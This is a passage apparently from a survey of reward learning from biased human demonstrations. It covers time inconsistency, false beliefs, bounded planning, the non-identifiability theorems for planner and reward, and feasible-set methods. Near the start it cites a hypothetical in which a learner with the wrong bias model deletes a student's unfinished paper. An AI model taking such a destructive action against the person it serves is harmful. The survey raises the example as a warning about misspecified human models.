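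A reward learner that knows people underestimate how long tasks take can correct for it, but assuming the wrong bias also does damage. Suppose the learner instead attributes the student's behaviour to a strong preference for immediate reward. It would then infer from the student's repeated long nights of writing that the student enjoys them. Shah and colleagues point out that such a system might delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

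Behaviour alone often doesn't show which bias caused it. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, tracked people's progress through a long real-world task and found that those who discounted future rewards more steeply procrastinated more. But *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Understanding Procrastination* showed that a simulated agent with ordinary exponential discounting can also procrastinate if its estimates of value are inaccurate.

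### Temptation

Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Exponential discounting, which uses a fixed discount factor γ, can't produce this reversal because delaying both payments by 30 days multiplies their values by the same factor.

Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55, which is less than $100 today. If both payments come 30 days later, the $110 is worth $3.44 and the $100 is worth $3.23, so the person prefers the $110.

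Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this into a teacher model. The teacher values an action a that lies d steps in the future as

$$EU_{s,d}(a) = \frac{R(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[EU_{s',d+1}(a')\right]$$

and picks among present actions, where d = 0, by the Boltzmann formula. The expectation runs over the next state s′ and the next action a′, so the teacher has to predict their own future choices. A naive planner assumes that they will weigh things later exactly as they do now. A sophisticated planner knows that a reward will look much bigger once it is close.

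Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with two walkers, Alice and Beth, who both prefer a vegetarian café to a donut shop. The shop has two identical branches. Suppose a donut is worth 4, the café is worth 14, and k = 1 for each step. One branch is two steps from the start. The other is three steps along the direct path to the café, which is six steps long.

Alice is naive. At the start, the café is worth 14/7 = 2 to her and the nearer donut 4/3 = 1.33, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the door of the second donut shop, the donut is worth 4 and the café, now three steps away, is worth 14/4 = 3.5, so she goes in. Beth is sophisticated and foresees this, so she takes an eight-step detour that avoids the second shop. The café is then worth 14/9 = 1.56 to her at the start, still more than the nearer donut.

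Neither route is optimal under any simple preference. Someone who wanted a donut should have gone to the nearer branch, and someone who wanted the café should have walked straight there. The standard model therefore treats both routes as noise. A reward learner given that Alice is naive, with k = 1 and a donut worth 4, can infer from her route that the café is worth between 9.3 and 16. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second one.

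In practice, the teacher's planning type is unknown, so Evans and colleagues gave their reward learner a prior over the teacher's rewards, beliefs, impatience and noise, and over whether the teacher is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount. The learner updates all of these jointly using Bayes' rule. In one test, the teacher ended up at the donut shop on two trips and took Beth's detour to the café on a third. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to the teacher preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

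These teachers had no true reward to check against, so Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is weak evidence that people's judgements agree with the model's. A study with 120 people gave clearer results. After seeing two trips that suggested a liking for the café, they gave their highest ratings to giving in to temptation as an explanation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation for Beth's. Other people, who saw a route without that history, more often mentioned a false belief (for example, that the walker didn't know about the nearer branch) or a plain preference. The experiments show that the model's inferences about temptation are much like people's, although people can also be wrong about what others want.

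*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour generally reveals too little about their reward to identify the correct optimal policy, even when the form of discounting is known. This is worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

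### False beliefs

As Rawat and Rust describe, economists and IRL researchers usually assume that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will do. A teacher who plans well from false beliefs still fits this assumption. Suppose that a robot's "left" button moves it down. A person who wants the robot to go to a charger on the left keeps pressing "left", and the robot moves towards the bottom of the room. A reward learner that assumes the person knows the controls will infer that they want something at the bottom.

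Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, keep the noisy choice rule but replace the true transition probabilities with the ones the teacher believes in, written T̂:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

Here V is a smoothed version of the value of the best action.

The method works in two stages. The system first observes the person on tasks where it knows the reward, and finds the beliefs that make the person's actions most probable. It then holds those beliefs fixed and infers the reward on a new task. One known task isn't enough for the first stage, because the belief "whatever I press, I'll get to the target" would explain every action. Using several tasks with different targets helps rule out such beliefs, because one set of beliefs must explain the person's actions on all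 of them.

Reddy and colleagues tested reward learning on a simulated teacher in a 7-by-7 grid, after scrambling the teacher's buttons. Standard IRL failed to learn the reward, while IRL that used the teacher's inferred beliefs recovered it accurately. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first.

The researchers also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down between two flags. The beliefs that best explained the players' actions matched a slower game than the real one, as if people underestimated gravity and the other forces. They then built an assistant that worked out where a player expected a button press to take the craft, and chose the action that would really take it there. With the assistant, players landed successfully much more often and crashed less. Their agreement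 with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that the fitted beliefs were useful, but weaker evidence that the players really held them, because a slower game would also help someone who understands the physics perfectly but reacts slowly. The study also didn't test whether the system could infer an unknown reward from human play. The method assumes that the teacher's beliefs stay the same, which Reddy and colleagues consider reasonable for people who have had some practice but still find the controls difficult.

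### Limited planning

A teacher who knows all the rules can still fail to plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studies a maze in which gems lie behind locked doors and each key works only once. In one example, the player uses a key to get closer to the blue gem, without realising that they need to collect two other keys first. This mistake puts the gem out of reach, even though it was the player's goal.

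In this model, the teacher first draws a random limit on how many positions to consider. They search the promising positions first, with some randomness, and settle on a partial plan that leads to a good position. They carry out this plan and then search again. The observing system keeps a set of guesses about the goal and the current plan, and gives more weight to the guesses that fit the latest moves. It extends a plan only when the teacher reaches the end of it, so it doesn't need to solve the whole task for every possible goal.

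In a pilot study, eight people judged which gem the player was after in ten recordings, six of which showed poor or failed plans. The system's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the people's average judgments, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann method. In one recording, the player doubled back to fetch a second key. People switched their guess from the yellow gem to the blue one, but the Boltzmann method still rated yellow more likely, because it assigns a fairly high probability to noise making a player undo their own moves.

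The bounded planner's advantage was less clear in simulated runs of the game. Three quarters of the way through, it ranked the right gem first in 74% of runs, compared with 80% for a Boltzmann method that had the unrealistic help of seeing the whole run in advance. At that point, the bounded planner gave the right gem a higher probability, 0.61 against 0.42 for the Boltzmann method. It also ranked the right gem first in 79% of runs by five human players, where guessing among the three gems would give 33%.

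In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer the planning budget of each person or group. They give the example of someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes for the blue one when the best route to the orange one is harder to find, even though that route is the same length as when it is easy to find. The Boltzmann formula can't explain this change because it depends on an action's true value, not on how hard that value is to work out.

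Inferring a budget could be slow because the system has to consider many possible budgets. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using search methods that improve an answer step by step. A 20-step search also produces the answer for every smaller budget, so calculating all of them takes no longer than calculating the 20-step answer alone.

In simulated mazes, this model predicted 44% of next moves correctly, against 20% for the Boltzmann model. But the simulated agents followed exactly the process the model assumed, and the gains almost disappeared with real people. In a game where one player describes a colour to another, when the researchers grouped players by skill, the model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, it did slightly worse. In chess, it predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for an existing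 method that adjusts a different part of the search. The inferred budgets did rise with players' ratings and with the time they had per move, so they seem to measure something real about planning even though they barely improve prediction.

### One equation for many biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, put many different biases into one form. They start from the Bellman update, the standard way to calculate how good each state is for someone who plans perfectly:

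$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\right]$$

If V₀ is 0 everywhere, the first update gives the best immediate reward, and each further update accounts for one more future step. The values converge, and the perfect planner picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Each bias changes one part of this equation.

**Illusion of control** changes the transition probabilities. People often overestimate how far they control random events, so the teacher plans with

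$$P_n(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)^n}{\sum_{s''} P(s'' \mid s,a)^n}$$

If a coffee grinder works 80% of the time, a teacher with n = 2 plans as if it worked 94% of the time. As n grows, the teacher comes closer to treating the likeliest outcome as certain. When n is below 1, the teacher underestimates how likely that outcome is, and at n = 0.1 plans as if the grinder worked little more than half the time.

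**Optimism** makes good outcomes seem likelier than they are:

$$P_\omega(s' \mid s,a) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)\, \exp\left(\omega\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\right]\right)$$

If a working grinder leads to coffee worth 2 and a jammed one leads to nothing, a teacher with ω = 1 plans as if the grinder worked 97% of the time. A negative ω makes the teacher pessimistic, so a teacher with ω = −1 plans as if it worked 35% of the time.

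**Loss aversion** changes the reward. The teacher replaces r with

$$f_c(r) = \begin{cases} \log(1+r) & r \ge 0 \\ -c\,\log(1+|r|) & r < 0 \end{cases}$$

where c sets how heavily losses count. An even chance of winning 10 or losing 3 is worth 3.5 on average. With c = 2 the win counts as 2.4 and the loss as −2.8, so the teacher refuses the bet.

A **myopic**, or short-sighted, teacher may use a smaller discount factor γ than the task specifies, so that future rewards fade too quickly, or may stop after h updates and ignore all later rewards. For example, someone who makes tea every morning because grinding coffee beans brings no immediate reward has h = 1.

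Chan and colleagues also soften the maximum over actions to produce Boltzmann noise, add a version of hyperbolic discounting, and model people who judge an experience by its most intense moment. They count a planner as irrational if it gets less than the maximum possible reward for at least one reward function. Whether myopia counts as irrational under this definition depends on whose discount factor is right. A person who cares little about the future would behave just like one who cares about it but doesn't look ahead, though only the first is getting what they want.

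### When a biased teacher reveals more

Chan and colleagues used simulated teachers because they couldn't give a person exactly one bias and nobody has direct access to a person's true reward function. They first generated 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to two next states. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 hypotheses about the reward function. The reward learner saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour, knew the teacher's exact bias, and applied Bayes' rule without approximation.

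The reward learner's score is its log loss, which is −log of the probability it gave to the true reward function. Lower is better. If all 64 hypotheses start out equally likely, a learner that has seen no data scores log 64, or 4.16.

Given enough data, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that led to better inference than a perfectly rational teacher did. The researchers had expected rational teachers to be the most informative. With 30 steps, the best setting was optimism with ω = 3.16, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 (where the teacher underestimates their control) and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

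A second experiment used a 5-by-5 grid of ice with holes and two rewards, where a step went sideways 20% of the time. The results were similar, and one layout shows how a short-sighted teacher can reveal more about the rewards than a rational one. The rational teacher goes around a hole to reach a reward of 4 whether the smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or 0, so a learner can't infer the smaller reward's value from that behaviour. A teacher who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward only if it is worth 1, which lets the learner tell the two values apart.

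Mutual information measures this. If π_R is the policy that the teacher follows when the reward function is R, then

$$I(R;\, \pi_R) = H(R) - H(R \mid \pi_R)$$

H(R) is the entropy of R, which measures the reward learner's initial uncertainty, and H(R | π_R) is the uncertainty that remains given the teacher's policy. With four equally likely reward functions, H(R) is log 4, or 1.39. If the teacher behaves the same way under all four, the mutual information is 0. If two of the reward functions lead to one policy and the other two to another, the mutual information is log 2, or 0.69.

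The third experiment was close to this textbook case. A simulated driver tried to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The reward learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on maintaining speed. The driver planned a fixed number of steps ahead, took the first step, then planned again.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 |
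| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 |

With a horizon of 7, the driver merged between the two cars whatever the weight, so the reward learner learned almost nothing about the weight. With a horizon of 3 or 5, a driver who cared enough about speed overtook the front car by going off the road, while the others merged. The figures are very close to those expected if the four weights split two and two between these behaviours at horizon 3, and one and three at horizon 5.

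A second inference method, which searches for the single best-fitting reward function, gave a similar result. The cosine similarity between the inferred and true weights, where 1 means they point in the same direction, was 0.999 at horizon 3 and 0.350 at horizon 7. This search started from the true weights, so it might do worse in practice.

Chan and colleagues also prove that the gap can be as large as the number of hypotheses allows. Suppose tea is worth 1, 2 or 3 more than coffee. A rational teacher always takes tea, so their choices don't show which value is correct. A noisy teacher with β = 1 takes tea 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on the value, so the reward learner can identify it from enough choices. This works only if the learner already knows β.

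The extra information matters most when the transition probabilities change, because a system can then no longer just copy a rational teacher. Chan and colleagues prove that the system may need information that such a teacher never revealed. They suggest training people to give deliberately short-sighted demonstrations, but didn't test this with people.

### When the reward learner assumes the wrong bias

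All of these gains depend on the reward learner modelling the bias correctly. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with a reward learner that treated every teacher as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The log loss rose sharply, by much more than it varied from one bias to another. In some cases the learner would have done better to ignore the teacher and keep its prior.

In the kitchen example, observing the teacher can leave a reward learner with a less accurate belief than not observing them would. Suppose tea is worth 1, and the learner assigns equal probability to coffee being worth 2 or 0. The teacher values coffee at 2 but looks only one step ahead, so they make tea five mornings in a row. If the learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational teacher with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, its probability that the teacher likes coffee falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and its log loss rises from 0.69 to 4.3. If it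 models the short-sightedness, it predicts tea whether or not the teacher likes coffee, so the probability stays at 0.5.

Getting the type of bias right seems to matter more than getting its details right. In many cases, a reward learner that assumed the correct type but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. A learner that confused the two forms of myopia, assuming a low γ for a teacher who looked only h steps ahead or the reverse, also did better than the one that assumed Boltzmann noise. But learning more from a biased teacher than from a rational one is harder than avoiding the worst errors, and Chan and colleagues say it still requires a precise model.

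The experiments may also understate how well the Boltzmann model can perform. The reward learner used a fixed β of 10, and Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β to the teacher removes much of the harm from some biases. Some of the harm in these experiments may therefore come from overconfidence.

A more serious limit is that each simulated teacher had a single, unchanging bias. The student with the late paper may have been both too optimistic and too impatient, and Chan and colleagues' results don't show how such errors combine. People are also inconsistent in their biases. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* criticizes methods that apply one correction to a whole situation, because they also discount the answers of people who didn't show the bias. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the teacher's planner from data instead of choosing one in advance, with mixed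 results.

### Tests since 2025

Much of the newer work still relies on simulated teachers. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer which parts of a scene a driver attends to. The traffic scenes came from real recordings, but the drivers were trained agents.

Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, study comparisons of a robot's actions near pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. They use prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risks. It combines loss aversion with a tendency to give small probabilities too much weight:

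$$w(p) = \exp\left(-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}\right)$$

Here γ sets how strongly the person distorts probabilities, and is not the discount factor. With γ = 0.61, one of the values used, the person treats a 1% chance roughly as if it were 8%. A reward learner that doesn't account for this may overestimate how much the person dislikes collisions.

When the simulated teacher followed prospect theory, a reward learner that modelled this bias had much lower regret than one that assumed the teacher averaged outcomes correctly. The simpler learner did better when the teacher did average correctly, because the other had to use some of its data to estimate a bias that wasn't there. Tung and colleagues leave tests on people to future work.

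*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses people's behaviour from two tasks. In one, 52 people guided a figure across a busy road within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. The model has one reward function but several planners. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything beyond. In the highway task, the planners' horizons ranged from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Another part of the model sets each planner's weight in each state, so the model can represent a person looking further ahead at some moments than at others.

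The model predicted 64.7% of actions in the crossing task on maps and traffic scenarios it hadn't trained on, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes people plan over the full horizon. On the highway, it predicted 71.8% of actions, compared with 62.9% for the standard method. These gains are larger than those Jacob and colleagues found for chess, perhaps because people had to act in real time. The inferred planning depth also correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsivity.

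However, the model learned a reward function consistent with the one from the standard method. Its better predictions therefore came mainly from a better account of how people plan, and they aren't evidence that the standard method was wrong about what people wanted.

To test whether modelling a bias improves the inferred reward, researchers need to know people's actual reward function. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught its participants a reward function, which set the points for each object and type of ground in a delivery game. They learned it by playing on maps that taught one or two ideas at a time, and then compared clips of the game. The same set-up could test reward learning with a model of bias, but it suits some biases better than others. People playing for points may well plan too few steps ahead, but they are unlikely to be tempted by food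 they see only in a picture, such as a donut.

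## Can a teacher's errors and goals both be learned from behaviour?

The teacher models described so far start from biases that researchers thought of in advance. A system that could infer both the planner and the reward from behaviour wouldn't need a list of biases. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued against this hope in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The "easy" version assumes unlimited data. Shah and colleagues cite the post to support the point that if the planner can be any function from rewards to policies, even infinite data can't rule out other explanations of the same behaviour.

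This matters because a system that only copied the student with the late paper would miss the deadline too.

Armstrong and Mindermann turned this problem into theorems.

### Every policy has several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the reward learner already knows how the environment works and what the teacher would do in every state, so it would learn nothing more from watching the teacher. It only has to split the teacher's policy π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

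Suppose someone makes tea on workdays and coffee at weekends. A friend might say that they prefer coffee but are short of time during the week. Three cruder explanations fit just as well:

| Planner | Reward function | How a system would help |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for tea on workdays and coffee at weekends, 0 for anything else | Make the same drinks |
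| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for tea on workdays and coffee at weekends, 0 for anything else | Make anything but those drinks |
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | Do anything at all |

These pairs are called degenerate because one half of each is trivial and the other just restates the policy. Anyone can build all three for any policy.

The friend's more sensible explanation also has an opposite. For any planner p, define the planner −p by

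$$(-p)(R) = p(-R)$$

Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. A rational person who wants R behaves the same way as an anti-rational person who wants −R and always does the worst they can for themselves.

Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because a planner that ignores its reward can return any policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that a cautious system can achieve little by looking for a policy that is acceptable whatever the person wants. For any policy, there is some reward function under which its regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy, is at least half the maximum possible. For example, suppose a system must serve one of two drinks, each with a reward between −1 and 1. Serving the wrong one can give a regret of up to 2. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst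 expected regret to 1, which is the lowest possible.

### Why more environments do not help

If someone still grinds beans when the machine makes only weak coffee, we can infer that they enjoy grinding, but only if we know that they plan well.

A rational person who loves coffee takes the best route to it in every kitchen. So does an anti-rational person who hates coffee, because they reliably bring about what they most dislike. Observing behaviour in new kitchens therefore cannot distinguish the two. The planner that ignores its reward also fits the behaviour, because it can return whatever the person does in each kitchen.

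### Why simplicity does not help

When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. This seems a good reason to reject a planner that just lists everything a person would do.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any pair that fits the teacher's behaviour contains a recipe for the policy, which is to run the planner on the reward function. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But the planner that ignores its reward needs only a program for the policy and a short instruction to return it every time. If c is the length of these short extra instructions, and p_π is the planner that always returns π, then for every pair (p, R) that fits,

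$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c \le K(p, R) + 2c$$

So this degenerate pair is among the simplest explanations. So are the other two, because a program for the policy also needs only a short addition to compute "1 if the person would do this, otherwise 0".

In the usual form of a simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability. If the sensible explanation is 100 bits longer than a degenerate one, the prior odds against the sensible one are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. Observing more behaviour doesn't change these odds, because both explanations predict it perfectly.

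Armstrong and Mindermann require that the extra instructions be short in the chosen programming language. This excludes invented languages in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every degenerate pair is enormously long. The requirement is mild, since in ordinary languages finding the action with the highest reward takes a short loop.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help either. If running time counts as well as length, the greedy planner is slow because it runs the whole policy once for each action it considers. But if planners can read the program that computes the reward, a slightly longer planner can detect this case and run the policy just once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs in the table, but a mixture that uses one pair in half of the states and another in the rest might still pass.

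The most doubtful premise is that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture, because a formal definition of "sensible" would probably solve the whole problem. They argue that a sensible explanation has to include much detail about people's errors. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner would have to specify the strength of this effect for each product and person. People also disagree about what counts as an error, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The policy doesn't settle these disagreements, so an explanation has to include the answers as additional information.

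That is plausible, but it isn't a proof. Even if the conjecture is false, the problem of opposites remains. Suppose the sensible explanation is the simplest of all, and its opposite is only three bits longer because of the minus signs. The prior then makes the sensible explanation only eight times as likely as the one in which the person wants the exact reverse.

### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and their judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, concern which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, the assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what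 they want is enough to exclude the anti-rational coffee hater.

Looking inside a person's head wouldn't remove the need for such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one pair of cards can beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites. Reading the procedure in her head might show whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above a half or below it, but we would still have to assume that the quantity we are reading is that estimate.

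The theorem therefore shows that reward learning needs some assumption from outside the data, not that it is impossible. The theorem leaves open how weak that assumption can be.

### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn a teacher's biases under fairly weak assumptions. They assumed that a teacher plans the same way in similar environments. This assumption alone can't rule out a teacher who wants the opposite of what their behaviour suggests and always plans badly, so they also assumed either that the system knows what the teacher wanted in some of the tasks or that the teacher is close to optimal.

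Their system represents the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Its layers imitate a perfect planner's repeated Bellman updates. The network is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in any of its settings, or in the reward function, would change the policy. If the system is given the rewards, it can adjust the network until the network predicts the teacher's actions. It can then freeze the network and, on a new task, adjust the reward function until the predicted actions match the observed ones.

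If no rewards are known, the system first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then uses the network to make an initial guess at the rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together. The system relies on the assumption that the teacher is close to optimal only to set this starting point.

The experiments used twelve simulated teachers. One was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive and one sophisticated), one was short-sighted, and two were over- or underconfident that the most likely outcome of a move would happen. The other six were noisy versions of these. The teachers moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and a move sometimes sent them sideways. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. The version with known rewards also received the rewards for 7,000 of them and inferred the rewards for the other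 1,000.

The researchers then planned optimally with each inferred reward function and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned. These are the averages, in per cent:

| Planner the system used | Six teachers without noise | Six noisy teachers | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, learned with some known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
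| Network, fixed as Boltzmann-rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, fixed as optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Exact optimal planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Among the systems that used a network, those that learned the planner did better on average than those that assumed one. But the network was an imperfect planner. When learning from an optimal teacher, the system with an exact planner earned 98% of the maximum, compared with 87% to 89% for those with learned networks. It also beat them on all five noiseless biased teachers, even though it assumed those teachers were unbiased. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work so well here because a biased teacher often still ends up at the best square, and a system that knows where that square is can go there and stay.

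They conclude that the loss from using a network is much larger than the gain from learning the bias. Their results for noisy teachers make this less clear. The exact planner did badly on these teachers, earning only 9% when the teacher had noise but no other bias, while the learned networks earned 91%. The experiment didn't include an exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise, so it shows that an accurate planner can matter more than a correct model of the bias, but not that learning the bias is pointless.

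A further test omitted the near-optimal start. The system adjusted an untrained network and the rewards together, and the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet for the optimal teacher, this system predicted 72% of moves on grids with new walls, more than any other method. The exact planner, whose rewards were the most useful, predicted only 26%, partly because several moves are often equally good. As Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies, a planner and a reward function can together predict behaviour well even when the reward function is useless.

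Shah and colleagues did not test any people, and few people could provide thousands of examples of their behaviour and say what they wanted in each. They also acknowledge that people may have different biases in different tasks, which would violate the assumption that the planner stays the same across tasks.

### Limiting how badly a teacher does

Another approach assumes a limit on how much reward a teacher loses through errors, but nothing about how the teacher errs. The reward learner keeps every reward function consistent with this limit, and these functions form a feasible reward set.

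*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines one optimal expert with others whose performance falls short by at most a known amount. Suppose the optimal expert chooses coffee over tea. We learn only that coffee is worth at least as much as tea. If a second person chooses tea, and we know that their choice is at most 0.3 worse than the best one, then coffee is worth at most 0.3 more than tea. The second person is informative because they chose differently and did nearly as well, whereas someone who copied the optimal expert would add no information.

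Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, show that the optimal expert isn't always necessary. They give each teacher k a limit ε_k and keep the reward functions r for which

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

where J_r(π) is the expected reward of policy π under r. The limits only make sense on a fixed scale, so the rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1.

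For example, suppose one teacher drinks coffee half the time and tea the other half. Another drinks coffee half the time and cocoa the other half. Each loses at most 0.5 compared with the best possible choice. If tea were worth 1 and the other drinks 0, the second teacher would lose 1, so the reward learner can exclude this reward function. It can also exclude the one that gives cocoa all the value, because the first teacher would then lose 1. If coffee has all the value, each teacher loses exactly 0.5, so this reward function stays in the set.

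Each new teacher can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove two results about how close the set comes to the truth. They measure the error as the most reward the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward function still in the set. This error is small if some mixture of the teachers' behaviour is close to optimal and the limits are tight. It can also be small when no teacher or mixture of teachers is close to optimal, provided that for every badly wrong reward function, some teacher's limit excludes it and that teacher's real loss is close to the limit.

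Even then, some useless reward functions remain. If all three drinks are worth a third, nobody loses anything by choosing any of them, so no limit can exclude this reward function. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward function in the set under which the teachers most outperform a clearly bad policy, such as choosing at random. In the example, this gives all the value to coffee, since the average teacher drinks it half the time and a random chooser only a third of the time.

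The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that move a traveller elsewhere. Each simulated teacher knew how to use only one portal and ignored the others. The method's error fell from 0.389 with one teacher to 0.043 with twenty. A maximum-entropy method, which fits a reward function to the pooled behaviour, barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. Because 19 of the 20 teachers ignored any given portal, using it looks like a mistake in the pooled data.

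A second test used a small language model and five simulated teachers. Each teacher could use one of five arithmetic tools correctly and made dummy calls to the others. The reward model should have preferred a fully correct answer to one with at most one error. It did so 64% of the time with one teacher and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would score.

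These gains are large, but they depend heavily on the limits. In the drinks example, a limit of 0.4 would exclude the true reward function, and a limit of 1 would exclude nothing. Whoever sets the limits must know roughly how much reward each teacher loses before knowing what the reward is. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking how well the result performs, but they consider finding a more principled method an open problem.

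### Estimating each teacher's expertise

If nobody can say how good each teacher is, a system can try to estimate it by comparing them. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that all the teachers share one true reward function r, but that teacher i acts on a distorted version r + b_i with their own rationality parameter β_i:

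$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\beta_i\, Q_{r+b_i}(s,a)\right)$$

Here b_i is teacher i's bias, and Q is the value of each action under the distorted reward. The system estimates r and every b_i and β_i together. Teachers with a higher β_i have more influence on the estimate of r.

Unlike pooling everyone's behaviour, this approach doesn't limit the system to the teachers' average performance. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that, under their model, standard maximum-entropy IRL learns a policy that earns exactly the teachers' average reward if each teacher gives the same number of demonstrations.

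But a shared reward and a shared bias can explain the same behaviour with equal likelihood. Suppose one teacher acts as if coffee were worth 3 more than tea, and another as if it were worth 1 more. The true difference might be 2, with biases of +1 and −1, or 0, with biases of +3 and +1. Both explanations fit equally well, so Beliaev and Pedarsani say they can't guarantee that their method recovers the true reward. Their practical version adds a penalty for large biases. If the penalty is on squared biases, the best estimate in this example is 2, the average of 3 and 1.

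This assumes that biases roughly cancel out across teachers. If everyone overrates coffee because of the same advertisement, the inferred reward will include that error. The main experiment fit this assumption because the researchers drew the simulated teachers' biases at random around zero. On these grids, their method earned 30% more reward on average than standard maximum-entropy IRL.

The researchers also mixed recordings of people playing two Atari video games with games played by a trained agent. The recordings had different colours and timing from the simulated game, so they were hard to learn from. Adding them raised the method's score from 768 to 910 in *Space Invaders* and from 8,049 to 9,336 in *Q\*bert*, while the same learning algorithm without the expertise estimates gained almost nothing from them. The method can therefore get some use out of poor data, but the higher scores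 don't show that the inferred reward was right, which the researchers checked only on the grids.

### Ranking the demonstrations

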